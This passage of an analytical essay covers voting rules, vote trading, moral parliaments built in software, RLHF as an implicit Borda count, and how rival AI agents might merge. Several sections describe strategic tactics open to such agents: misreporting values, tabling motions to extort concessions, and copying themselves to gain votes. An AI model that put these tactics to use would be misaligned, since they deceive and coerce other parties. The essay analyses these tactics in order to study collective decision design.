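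Vote trading is closely related to majority cycles, and Koehler claimed in 1975 that the two arise under the same conditions. With three agents, none of whom has a majority, any two who gain from a trade form a majority that prefers the new package to the one without trades. By an earlier result, only the package without trades can be a Condorcet winner, so if any trade is profitable, there is no Condorcet winner. In the six-motion example, the packages in the four rows of the table form a cycle. Each row after the first beats the one above it by two agents to one, and all three agents prefer the first row to the last.

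With five voters, trading can begin even when there is a Condorcet winner, and can lead away from it. The table shows an example from Casella and Palfrey, with each voter's value for passing each of three motions.

| | Motion A | Motion B | Motion C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Voter 2 | −7 | 1 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 4 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Voter 5 | 4 | −1 | 2 |

Without trades, all three motions pass, and a majority prefers this to every other package. Voters 2 and 3 then trade to defeat A and B, voters 4 and 5 trade to restore them, and voters 1 and 3 trade to defeat B and C. Now only A passes, and no further trade is profitable. Voter 2 started at −2, rose to 4 with the first trade and ended at −7, the value of its worst possible package, although everybody kept every agreement.

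### Vote trading in the laboratory

Voters in this model look only at the immediate effect of a trade. To find out how people behave, Casella and Palfrey (2017) ran an experiment with 85 Columbia University students, reported in *Trading Votes for Votes*. Committees of five voted on two or three motions. Each student could see what every motion was worth to every member and could post an offer to exchange a vote on one motion for a vote on another. When somebody accepted an offer, the student who had made it saw what the result would be and could still refuse. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten more seconds after each trade. A computer then cast all the votes.

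Casella and Palfrey used three tables of values, one with two motions and two with three, chosen so that profitable trades would lead to only one stable package. The committees ended with a stable allocation in 76 per cent of rounds with two motions and 64 per cent of rounds with three. More than 80 per cent of rounds ended at most one trade away from a stable allocation. The theory predicted that a member would end with extra votes on a motion in 14 cases and with fewer in 15, and the average change was in the predicted direction in all 29.

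The individual trades fit the theory less well. Only 17 to 26 per cent immediately benefited both traders, compared with the 1 to 3 per cent that random trading would have produced. More than 40 per cent made no difference to either trader's payoff. Many trades moved votes to motions that mattered more to the traders without changing any result, perhaps as a precaution against later trades. Because such votes strengthened the side that was already winning, the most common result in every version was the one that would have occurred without trading.

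The students also did not foresee where trading would lead. Fewer than 10 per cent of trades left both traders better off at the end of the round than just before the trade, and on average a trade was twice as likely to leave the traders worse off as better off. AI agents might look further ahead than students with three minutes, but they would also have to predict everyone else's trades. The experiment does not show how much people gain from good trades, because in all three tables the package without trades also had the highest total payoff.

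### Buying votes and saving them

Voters could also trade votes for money or some other resource that everyone values, but in theory this works badly. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, study a vote market held before a single yes-or-no decision. In the equilibrium they construct, if anyone trades, one voter ends up as dictator, and the market can leave the voters worse off than a simple majority vote would. Casella, Palfrey and Turban, in *Vote Trading with and without Party Leaders*, compare two ways for opposed groups to buy and sell votes. They find that the minority wins too rarely when group leaders arrange the trades and too often when individuals trade anonymously in a market.

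A voter can also move its own votes from one motion to another. Casella (2005) proposed storable votes, which give committee members a fixed number of votes to use over a series of decisions, with the European Central Bank as her example. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested the idea in the laboratory in *An experimental study of storable votes*. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2021), a review of the field, concludes that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient and that methods that let voters shift their own votes do better.

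With storable votes, Bostrom's ten utilitarians could pool their votes from ten motions and cast all 100 on the one they care about most. If the ninety egoists spread their votes evenly, they have 90 on each motion and lose that one. But if the egoists expect this, they can move eleven votes from the other motions and win it by 101 to 100. The utilitarians' power therefore depends on the egoists not knowing which motion the utilitarians will choose. We can stipulate that imagined delegates don't know this, but rival agents may well find out.

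Storable votes do help an outsider defend itself. Suppose each agent in the six-motion example has six votes to distribute as it likes. If each casts three votes against each of the two motions it opposes, all six motions fail and everyone gets 6. But an agent that expects the others to do this needs only one vote to defeat each of the two motions it opposes. It can use its remaining four votes to pass one of the other motions, which gives it 8. It doesn't need a trading partner, but it has to guess how the others will vote, and if it is unsure, it has to compare lotteries again.

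### One motion at a time or all at once

If the agents neither trade nor save votes, they may pass a series of motions that all of them regret. Suppose again that the failure of each of the six motions is worth 5 to its opponent. If the agents vote on each motion separately, all six pass and each agent gets 8, when each could have had 10. Newberry and Ord describe the same problem for moral theories. Because a theory's credence fixes its number of delegates, a parliament that takes decisions one by one cannot take into account that a decision matters much more to one theory than to another. It can therefore choose a sequence of acts that is worse than some other sequence according to every theory.

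This problem shrinks as the parliament combines more decisions, and it disappears if the parliament settles everything in one vote. Newberry and Ord think such a vote would be too complicated to offer practical guidance. Thirty yes-or-no motions can be combined into more than a billion packages. Newberry and Ord recommend using the parliament for the kind of decisions philosophers usually discuss, which have reasonably clear options and significant moral stakes. This is sensible advice for a person, but it leaves the problem unsolved, as they recognise. They add that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting this problem, citing Nick Beckstead's finding that any approach to uncertainty is either reckless, too timid or intransitive.

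Rival agents face a similar choice when they merge. They can settle everything at once, as in the grandest world of the Nash model, or merge first and vote on motions as they arise. If they choose among all packages by majority vote, they will usually get cycles. If a motion's failure is worth 5 to the agent who opposes it, all three agents prefer defeating every motion to passing every motion. But One and Two would rather pass the two motions that Three opposes and defeat the other four, which gives them 14 each and Three nothing. Three can then offer One 16 and take 9 for itself by defeating both motions that One opposes and one that it opposes itself, and passing the rest. The agents would need a rule for breaking such cycles, such as a maximal lottery over packages, and every vote would again require rankings of lotteries or an agreed way to do without them.

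### Motions that nobody needs

Voting on motions as they arise also raises the question of who may propose them. An agent can table a motion that would hurt another agent just to get a concession for dropping it. Suppose the agents use proportional chances voting, and Three tables a motion that would make Two lose 10. Three's twenty votes give it a 20 per cent chance of passing, so Two's expected loss is 2, and Two should be willing to give up anything worth less than that to have the motion withdrawn. Three can then table another motion for the same purpose.

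The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the related worry that delegates might threaten to vote against something important so that others would buy their votes. A participant in the *Polymath* thread replied that a majority threshold would prevent this, because a lone opponent could do no damage. But Bostrom's lottery is meant to remove that threshold, and if it gives ten utilitarians votes they can sell, they can also use those votes to make threats.

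Majority rule does not stop the practice entirely. One could propose a motion to move resources from Three to Two, with a small share for One. Two would vote for it and Three against it, so One's vote would decide. Two and Three would then each have to offer One something for its vote. One would gain whichever offer it accepted, and Two and Three would need only their rankings of packages to make their offers.

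A rule against this is hard to write. The agents could ban motions that the proposer does not want to pass, but One does want this motion to pass, if only slightly. They could fix the agenda before anyone bargains, but then they would have to bargain over the agenda. If every new motion needed everyone's consent, Three could block this one, but any agent could also block useful motions or demand something in return for letting them through. Casella and Palfrey take the list of motions as given and leave agenda-setting to later work. A morally uncertain person can also take her list as given, but rival agents propose the motions themselves.

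### What binding agreements change

When agents vote on motions in turn, trades between rivals also depend on promises. If nothing enforces these promises, the agent whose promised vote comes later can take the benefit and then vote as it likes. The other agent will expect this and refuse to trade. Transferable ballots, like Casella and Palfrey's, solve this problem because the buyer casts the vote.

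But more reliable promises are not always better for everyone. In the six-motion example with values of 3 and 2, agents that cannot make binding deals vote as they please, so all the motions pass and each agent gets 8. If pairs can make binding deals, each agent may end up with 6. If the failure of a motion is worth 5 instead of 3, however, binding deals between pairs raise everyone from 8 to 10.

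An agreement among all three can protect the 8. Suppose they give Two every vote on the motions that One opposes, Three every vote on the motions that Two opposes, and One every vote on the motions that Three opposes. Every motion passes, because the agent that holds the votes on it favors it. One wants votes that Two holds, Two wants votes that Three holds, and Three wants votes that One holds, so no pair can gain by trading. If all three traded in a circle, they would all be worse off.

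All three would accept this arrangement if the alternative were 6 each. But at the start, any two of them could get 9 or 10 by trading first, so an agent that expects to be one of those two has a reason to hold out. Binding agreements about votes cover only motions that have already been proposed, and they do not stop an agent from inventing new ones or exaggerating what it needs in return for its vote. A trader can also still lose from deals that others make later, as Voter 2 did.

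## Parliaments built with AI systems

Several groups have implemented these proposals in software, either to help one system act under moral uncertainty or to combine the views of many people. In most of these systems, one designer writes the delegates, sets their weights and counts the votes, so no delegate can lie about its preferences or leave. In one early experiment, however, the delegates learned to vote selfishly.

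### Selfish voters with a budget

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, replaced the usual single reward with one for each moral theory and chose each theory's credence themselves. They could not simply add up the rewards, because they wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its rewards.

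Their first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At each step, each theory casts a vote of any size for or against every available action. The program multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, carries out the action with the highest total and deducts the votes cast from the budgets. Each theory is a separate learner that tries to do as well as possible by its own standard, so training searches for a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory can gain by changing its strategy alone. The method is closer to storable votes and, despite its name, is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution.

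Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting on small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch that diverts it into one bystander. Utilitarianism counts every harm, so it scores doing nothing as −X and flipping the switch as −1. Deontology counts only harms that the agent causes, so it scores them as 0 and −1. When X is large, a modest credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify flipping the switch. But because only one decision mattered, both theories used their whole voting budget on it, and the theory with more credence won regardless of X.

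When each episode contained two trolley problems, and the number of lives in the second was unknown during the first, the theories had a reason to save votes, so the first decision began to depend on the stakes.

A second grid world adds the option of pushing a large man in front of the trolley.

| | Push the man | Switch, hitting two people | Do nothing, hitting X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
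| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, the switch is the obvious compromise, because it is nearly the best option for both utilitarianism and deontology. But like M, no theory ranks it first, and Nash voting almost never chose it. It chose the favourite of whichever theory had slightly more credence. Newberry and Ord's delegates would have negotiated before voting, but the theories here had no way to bargain.

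Ecoffet and Lehman then hid the opponent's identity during training. They randomly gave each of the two voters the aims of utilitarianism, deontology or an invented theory that swaps deontology's scores for pushing and switching. The agent then sometimes did choose the switch. This gives some experimental support to Bostrom's idea that ignorant delegates compromise more, although these voters knew the voting rule but not their opponent's identity. Rival agents that have studied each other would be in the original situation, where the stronger one took everything.

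Nash voting had other problems that would matter to rivals. Training often failed to converge, and in some cases there may be no stable equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman also worried that a theory might steer the agent into situations where its opponent had a lot to lose, so that the opponent would use up its voting budget. They did not test this, but it is the same tactic as proposing a harmful motion to win concessions for withdrawing it.

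### Votes worked out by the designer

Ecoffet and Lehman blamed tactical voting for both failures, so in their second method, variance voting, the theories no longer choose their votes. The program calculates the votes from what each theory has learned about the value of each action. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total future value, according to theory *i*, of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the joint policy. The agent chooses the action with the largest value of

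Σᵢ *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / *σ*ᵢ

Here *C*ᵢ is the credence in the theory and *μ*ᵢ(*s*) is the average of its values over the available actions. The program finds *σ*ᵢ by taking the variance of the theory's values across actions, averaging it over the situations the agent meets and taking the square root. Dividing by *σ*ᵢ removes the theory's unit, so the method, like the Nash bargaining solution, needs cardinal utilities but no common unit. Because *σ*ᵢ is based on an average over many situations, a theory still has more influence when more than usual is at stake for it.

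Variance voting does compromise. If X is 10 and, for simplicity, we calculate *σ* from this decision alone, the agent flips the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is between about 23 and 88 per cent. In the experiments, it also flipped the switch when the credences were fairly similar, and did so more often as X rose.

The method failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the simple trolley problem. Utilitarianism scores this option −300 and deontology −10, so neither would ever choose it, yet adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. The doomsday option raises utilitarianism's *σ* much more than deontology's, so the difference between ten deaths and one shrinks after dividing by *σ*. If X is 10 and we again calculate *σ* from the single decision, utilitarianism needs 50 per cent of the credence to win without the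 doomsday option and about 77 per cent with it. Nash voting did not have this problem. One could delete options that every theory dislikes, but Ecoffet and Lehman could not see how to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

If the agents were rivals, one in deontology's position would want to put doomsday on the agenda. Agents that reported their own values could also gain by lying. Suppose utilitarianism has 60 per cent of the weight in the case with the large man and X is 10. If it reports its values honestly, the acting agent flips the switch. If it claims that flipping the switch is as bad as doing nothing, the acting agent pushes the man, which is utilitarianism's favourite option. Variance voting avoids such lies only because the designer can read each theory's values directly. Rivals would have to give one another the same access.

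Ecoffet and Lehman also trained the system under many credences, so that a designer could change them later without retraining. This is convenient for a person whose moral views shift, but if rival agents merged, whoever controlled the credences could rewrite their agreement.

### Delegates made from language models

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) presents a parliament in which language models represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that writes an answer to a moral question, a modifier that rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 according to the delegate's theory.

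1. Each generator answers the question.
2. The answers pass around the circle until every modifier has revised every answer except its own delegate's.
3. Each evaluator scores all the final answers.
4. The program multiplies the scores by the credences and selects the answer with the highest total.

In their example, twenty people stranded on an island must divide a limited amount of food. The deontologist first proposes equal shares because everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian changes this to shares in proportion to people's stated calorie needs. The virtue ethicist then adds that the survivors should not lie about those needs.

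Training rewards the modifiers when an answer suits their own theory and when it suits all the theories together, with a bonus if it wins. To discourage what Ouwerx and colleagues call a "people pleaser", the bonus applies only if the delegate's own evaluator also rates the answer favourably. The modifiers might still learn to replace an answer entirely instead of improving it. If they could only add text, they might write that the previous proposal is immoral and then recommend their own.

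Ouwerx and colleagues describe delegates who debate and vote in the belief that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome. The procedure the researchers specify is instead a weighted sum of scores, which corresponds to range voting or, if the scores share a unit, to maximising expected choiceworthiness. Using a scale from 0 to 1 imposes a common unit without justification, since nothing shows that 0.6 from the deontologist means the same as 0.6 from the utilitarian.

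They tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT forty answers that people had scored for each theory, then asked the models to score twenty new ones. For comparison, each model also gave the twenty answers a single moral score without seeing examples. The table shows the sum of the squared differences from the human scores.

| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no examples | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.60 |
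| Three scores, forty examples | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |

Ouwerx and colleagues take the improvement as strong evidence that evaluators with several theories are closer to human ethics. But only the three-score version had examples, so the comparison changes two things at once. Their published scores imply that the best single score for each of the twenty answers would give a total error of about 2.8, lower than any of the three parliaments achieved. So the improvement may come mostly from the examples, which showed the models how generous the human scorers were. The human scores were also somewhat inconsistent, since two almost identical answers, both saying that one should always keep promises, received 0.8 and 0.6 for virtue ethics.

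The experiment therefore shows nothing about how the delegates would bargain. Ouwerx and colleagues also suggest using parliaments for real interests, such as countries negotiating a treaty. A country that supplied its own evaluator would do best if the evaluator gave 1 to the answer the country wanted and 0 to every other answer, as with the invented utility numbers of One, Two and Three.

### One parliament under several rules

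The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a moral parliament tool for donors who are unsure how to give. The user fills a parliament with worldviews, in proportion to their credence in each, and the tool recommends how to divide a budget. Each worldview has scores for the importance of, for example, animals, future people, justice and avoiding risk. Each of 19 hypothetical projects has scores for how much it serves those concerns and how large its effects would be. The tool combines the two sets of scores into a utility for each project under each worldview, and the user picks a rule for dividing the budget.

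To see how much the rule matters, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. It gave about two thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism, following a 2019 survey, and offered the parliament nine projects in global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes. In a later paper, *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues gave equal weight to six worldviews, including a utilitarian and a libertarian one, and asked how a local government should spend a grant for fighting COVID-19.

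| Rule | Nine charity projects | Five COVID-19 projects |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly preventing catastrophes | No result, since the worldviews have equal weight |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI | Vaccine research only |
| Ranked voting | Shrimp welfare (ranked-choice voting) | Vaccine outreach (Borda rule) |
| Approval voting | A mixture from different cause areas | Vaccine outreach and vaccine research |
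| Each worldview spends its own share | The widest spread, together with Nash bargaining | Several projects, but not mask mandates |

The worldviews and their numbers stay the same within each column, so the differences come only from the rule. Rethink Priorities concludes that someone who is uncertain about morality must also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty. Rivals would have a more practical problem, because each could run the tool first and then insist on the rule that favoured it.

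The rules also differ in how they respond to stakes. When Rethink Priorities multiplied by ten the assumed effect of a fund that campaigns for laws against existential threats, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining came to favour the fund, but approval voting did not. Rethink Priorities also notes that delegates who place an enormous value on saving lives have very little influence if the parliament uses the median valuation, and could have much more if it maximises expected choiceworthiness. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would therefore give a rival agent a reason to claim extreme values.

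Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next option on each ballot. Among One, Two and Three, it would eliminate M, the Condorcet winner, in the first round because nobody ranks it first. R would be eliminated next, and Three's 20 votes would pass to Q, which would beat P by 55 to 45.

Some results depend on settings the designers chose. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that, by default, a delegate approves any allocation that gives it at least 80 per cent of the utility it could get from its ideal one. Suppose One, Two and Three value M at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 respectively, their favourites at 1 and their last choices at 0. At the 80 per cent threshold, each approves only its favourite, so P wins with 45 votes. At 50 per cent, all three approve M, so M wins. But M also wins at 80 per cent if 2 is added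 to every utility, which leaves the agents' preferences unchanged, because each agent then gets 2.6 or 2.7 out of a possible 3 from M. The threshold therefore works only if utilities have a meaningful zero, which even cardinal utilities need not have.

The tool applies the Borda rule only to allocations that give the whole budget to one project, because comparing every possible division would take too long. Its bargaining starts from the same no-deal outcome as the Moral Marketplace Theory, and Rethink Priorities reports that deals are fairly rare. Two worldviews with different favourites can make a deal if they share a second choice worth more than half as much as its favourite to each of them, but all the other worldviews have to benefit too.

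The tool assumes that worldviews know one another's preferences and cannot vote strategically, which is reasonable when they all belong to one person. Rethink Priorities is less sure what to assume when the delegates stand for people in a group. It leaves open whether worldviews should be able to extort concessions from one another and how one could formally forbid this.

In Clatterbuck and colleagues' tool, participants state only their values, and experts score how well each project serves those values. Participants therefore need no expertise in vaccines or hospitals, but the experts have a great deal of influence, since raising a project's score for one concern can change who supports it. Rivals would have to agree on the experts as well as on the decision rule.

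### Delegates learned from people's choices

Other systems build their delegates from people's choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2019 system for distributing donations from a food bank. It showed participants pairs of possible recipients, learned a model of each participant's priorities from the answers and had the models vote by the Borda rule. The learned models predicted participants' choices better than models the participants had specified themselves, and the participants also preferred them. A similar 2018 system for self-driving cars merged everyone's models into one before applying a voting rule.

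In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) used the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failing brakes should hit. They defined six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who cross legally. For each person, they measured how often the choices followed each principle and treated that frequency as the person's credence in it. They then divided the 100 seats of a parliament among the principles according to the average credences.

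The parliament decided the dilemmas again using majority vote, My Favourite Theory and the Borda rule. Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected and how many it violated. The Borda rule seemed to do best on average, but results varied widely between dilemmas, and the researchers say it would be misleading to call the rule significantly better.

The test could not show much about the Borda rule because every dilemma has only two options. With no middle places to score, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote unless some delegates are indifferent. In this version, each delegate gave an option 1, 0 or −1, so the only advantage over a majority vote was that delegates could abstain when their principle gave no guidance. The count also treats every principle alike, however few delegates it has, so it does not measure whether a decision respects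 the parliament's weights.

Kuilman and colleagues think the choice of principles matters more than the choice of voting rule. They left out virtue ethics because they could not turn it into a formula, so people who think that way had no proper delegate. They also warn that a car might learn the wrong version of a principle, for instance by treating anyone halfway across the road as crossing legally.

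The respondents had no reason to lie, because their answers did not affect any decision. If a food bank or car maker announced that it would use such answers to build delegates, an organisation that stood to gain could train its supporters to answer strategically. The delegates would then represent the supporters' stated preferences rather than their real ones.

### A hidden Borda count in reward learning

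Developers already combine people's judgements on a much larger scale when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores each answer. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that this is a form of social choice. Someone still has to decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and how to combine them. In their view, the method makes these moral decisions less visible but does not avoid them.

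The hidden rule turns out to be the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in 2023 for people who differ in ways that the data do not record. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of somebody preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is *F*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where *r* is the reward and *F* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the data contain every pair of answers equally often, and let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of people who actually prefer *a* to *b*. The best-fitting rewards then satisfy the following equation for every answer *a*:

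Σ_b *F*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) = Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of *a*, the average number of answers that people rank below it. The left-hand side increases with the reward of *a*, so rewards and Borda scores rank the answers in the same order.

In our example, One, Two and Three could be groups that make up 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the people who compare answers. The shares of comparisons that M wins against P, Q and R would then add up to 2.00, which is its Borda total when the weights are written as fractions of one. The sums for the other answers would also match their Borda totals, so the reward model would rank M first although nobody chose the Borda rule.

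The gaps between the fitted rewards reflect how many people agree, not how strongly anyone feels, even though the rewards look like cardinal utilities. If everyone slightly prefers one answer to another, the fitted gap is huge. If half the people detest an answer and the other half slightly prefer it to the alternative, the two answers may get the same reward.

The weaknesses of the Borda rule carry over too. If the data include two slightly inferior versions of P, P gets the highest reward. This can happen by accident because developers often take the answers for comparison from the model itself, and if the model writes many similar answers of one kind, the best of them gains an advantage. If some pairs appear more often than others, the result also depends on which pairs people see. A group with 35 per cent of the votes can also get Q by lying about M, as Two could.

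### Training towards a maximal lottery

A reward model has to put all answers on one scale, even if majority preferences form a cycle. In 2023 Munos and colleagues proposed using a model of pairwise preferences instead, and training the language model to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In 2025 Maura-Rivero, Lanctot, Visin and Larson pointed out that this approximates a maximal lottery, and proposed it as a replacement for the usual method.

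For the three groups, the trained model would always answer M, even if the data included inferior versions of P. In a cycle like the one in Jason's hiring decision, it would vary its answers among the three applicants. A reward model would instead assign the highest reward to C, and training on it would push the model towards recommending C every time.

When a disputed question has only two answers, both methods train the model to give the majority's answer every time, however large the minority. A random ballot would sometimes give the minority's answer, which might be better for a political question and worse for a medical one. An agent with 45 per cent of the power could refuse to merge on these terms, but the people who compare answers for a developer cannot take their share of the model and leave, so the training does not depend on their consent.

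## Choosing the rule, the weights and the members

Rival agents can refuse a deal and fight, so they have to agree on a voting rule, each agent's weight and who belongs to the joint agent. A morally uncertain person picks the rule herself, uses her credences as the weights, and removes a theory from the parliament only when she stops believing in it.

### Voting on how to vote

For One, Two and Three, plurality voting selects P, ranked-choice voting selects Q and the Borda rule selects M. Each agent can work this out before the vote, so it can rank the rules by how it ranks their outcomes.

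| Agent | Weight | Ranking of the rules, best first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | Plurality (P), Borda (M), ranked-choice (Q) |
| Two | 35 | Ranked-choice (Q), Borda (M), plurality (P) |
| Three | 20 | Borda (M), ranked-choice (Q), plurality (P) |

If the agents vote on which rule to use, they need a rule for that vote. Under plurality, plurality wins with 45 votes. Under ranked-choice voting, the Borda rule drops out first and Three's votes pass to ranked-choice voting, which beats plurality 55 to 45. Under the Borda rule, the Borda rule scores 120 and the others 90 each. Each rule selects itself, so voting on how to choose the rule, or on how to choose that, would bring the agents no closer to agreement. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this regress in their 1962 book, but Barbera and Jackson (2000) note in *Choosing How to Choose* that Buchanan and Tullock then sidestepped it and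 turned to the role of unanimous consent.

Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, with three or more options, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only a dictatorship selects itself whatever the voters' rankings are. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, reports that later work extended the result to choices between two options.

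Agents that different developers build separately may already be trained to follow different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how such rules can conflict, using a game in which two agents get nothing unless they pick the same plan. One plan gives 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the other gives 2 to each. An agent that maximises the total prefers the first plan, one that maximises the smaller payoff prefers the second, and one that maximises the product prefers a coin toss between them, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average. In a repeated version of this game and in a game about collecting coins, learning agents that could follow only one such principle failed to cooperate when their principles differed.

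Agents that could switch between principles cooperated significantly more. But an agent that will accept several principles is easy to exploit, because a rival can insist on the one it likes best. If both agents insist, they again have no shared principle. Stastny and colleagues conclude that flexibility cannot remove this trade-off between cooperating and avoiding exploitation. Their three principles all require cardinal utilities, but agents that can only rank outcomes face the same choice between being flexible and being stubborn, as the table of rules shows.

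### Outcomes that someone would fight to avoid

In economics, a participation constraint requires that every party do at least as well as it would with no deal. In this example, the constraint does more to settle the dispute than any vote on rules could. Two and Three would reject plurality voting because it selects P, and for both of them the fight stochastically dominates P. For the same reason, One would reject any rule that selected R. If the agents delete P and R, only M and Q remain. One and Three prefer M to Q, so M wins by 65 to 35 under plurality, ranked-choice voting and the Borda rule.

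The rules agree here because only two acceptable options are left, and with three or more they could disagree again. Agent Two could also claim that it would rather fight than accept M, and its ranking would not contradict this. An agent that accepts a rule in advance may still reject the result, as the losers of a random ballot would.

The participation constraint is also harder to apply when the options are not yet known. A joint agent would face many decisions that its members could not foresee when they merged. The members could not remove the unacceptable options in advance, so they would need a rule whose results they would accept most of the time.

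### Choosing before the options are known

Agents that do not yet know what they will vote on cannot tell which rule will favour them on a particular question. Barbera and Jackson study how voters with one vote each choose a rule in this position. The voters will decide between keeping the status quo and making a change, and a rule is the number of votes *s* needed for a change. Each voter knows only the probability that it will favour the change, and wants the outcome it favours.

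Once voters know whether they favour a change, a vote on the rule makes no difference to the outcome. If at least *s* of them favour the change, they can pass it and block any new rule that would stop it. If fewer than *s* favour it, they also lack the votes to lower *s*. A vote on the rule therefore matters only earlier, when voters must judge the rule by how often they expect to win.

Suppose a voting rule requires *s* votes to make a change. Barbera and Jackson call the rule self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than *s* voters prefer the alternative. Majority rule can fail this test. Suppose three of five members each support 10 per cent of proposed changes, the other two each support 90 per cent, and their opinions are independent. Under majority rule, the two eager members usually need only one more vote, and each cautious member gets the outcome it wants about 84 per cent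 of the time. If a change needed four votes, that would rise to about 91 per cent. The three cautious members would therefore vote to require four votes, and under majority rule their three votes are enough. The four-vote rule is self-stable, because lowering the threshold takes four votes and only two members want to lower it.

For some groups, no rule passes the test if it governs its own replacement. Barbera and Jackson therefore consider constitutions with one rule for ordinary business and another for changing that rule. If amendments need four votes, the five members keep majority rule. Every group has a self-stable constitution of this kind, but majority rule with a two-thirds requirement for amendments is not self-stable for some groups.

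A voting threshold is not protected if a smaller share of the vote can change it. School bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change this requirement by passing a proposition. In 2000, a proposition to lower it to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote.

Barbera and Jackson assume equal votes, which rival agents will rarely have. Gafni allows unequal weights and uses the same rule for ordinary motions and for motions to replace the rule. He wants to understand how power concentrates, especially in decentralised autonomous organisations, which govern themselves through votes recorded on a blockchain. A minimal winning coalition is a group that can pass a motion but could not if any one member left. Assuming that indifferent voters keep the existing rule, Gafni proves that a weighted majority rule is safe from replacement, whatever beliefs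 about future motions the voters share, if and only if every minimal winning coalition has at most two members.

With weights of 45, 35 and 20, any two agents can pass a motion and no agent can do so alone, so majority rule among One, Two and Three is safe in this sense. Suppose One and Two consider replacing it. They already get their way whenever they agree about a motion, and when they disagree, exactly one of them gets its way under any rule. The sum of their chances of getting their way is therefore already as large as possible, so no new rule can raise both chances.

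But the assumption about indifferent voters matters. Suppose each agent is equally likely to support or oppose any motion, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each gets its way three quarters of the time. If One and Two adopted a rule that passes a motion only when they both support it, each would still get its way three quarters of the time, but Three's rate would drop to one half. One and Two would gain nothing from this change, but they could still make it. Gafni proves that under these conditions, if indifferent voters may vote for a change, only a dictatorship is safe from replacement.

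An agent with only ordinal preferences can judge a voting rule by how likely it is to win under that rule when there is a single yes-or-no motion, because a higher chance of its preferred result stochastically dominates a lower one. Over a series of motions of unequal importance, a rule might let the agent win more often but lose the votes it cares about most. To compare such rules, the agent has to compare lotteries over packages of results, each covering all the motions.

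Agents might agree more easily if they chose the rule before they knew even their own probabilities or weights. Barbera and Jackson mention a vote behind such a "veil of ignorance", but note that it would only set a starting point, since later votes could replace any rule that was not self-stable. Imagined delegates can be kept behind a veil, but rival agents would have to negotiate early, before it became clear which of them would be strongest, and they would already know their own aims.

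### Where weights come from

A person's credence in a theory should change only with evidence and argument, and the theory cannot act to increase it. Rival agents have no equivalent basis for setting their weights. They could use power, resources or equal shares, but an agent could act to increase its weight under any of these.

If weights follow the odds of winning a fight, every agent has a reason to arm before the talks, using up resources that could have served someone's aims. An agent can also exaggerate its strength or sincerely overestimate it. Suppose the agents are dividing 100 units of resources, and One expects to win 55 from a fight, Two 45 and Three 25. These expectations add up to 125, so no division satisfies all three, although a neutral observer might say that they are all too optimistic.

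Resources such as energy, land or computing hardware are easier to count. But if the weights depend on what each agent holds on the day of the merger, agents will rush to seize resources beforehand. Using holdings from a past date, which nobody can now change, would remove the reason to rush, but an agent that had since become much stronger might prefer to fight.

Equal shares give agents no reason to acquire weapons or land for the sake of votes, but they reward agents for copying themselves. If One made two independent copies of itself with the same aims, the three of them would hold three fifths of the votes. The agents would need a test of whether two programs count as one party, which would be hard to write if programs could make their copies slightly different. Strong agents would also have little reason to accept equal shares. Under pairwise majority voting, though, One would lose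 nothing by moving from shares of 45, 35 and 20 to equal shares, since any two of the three agents have a majority either way.

How much an agent gains by inflating its weight depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | What One needs in order to get P |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | More than half the votes |
| Borda rule | More than two thirds of the votes |
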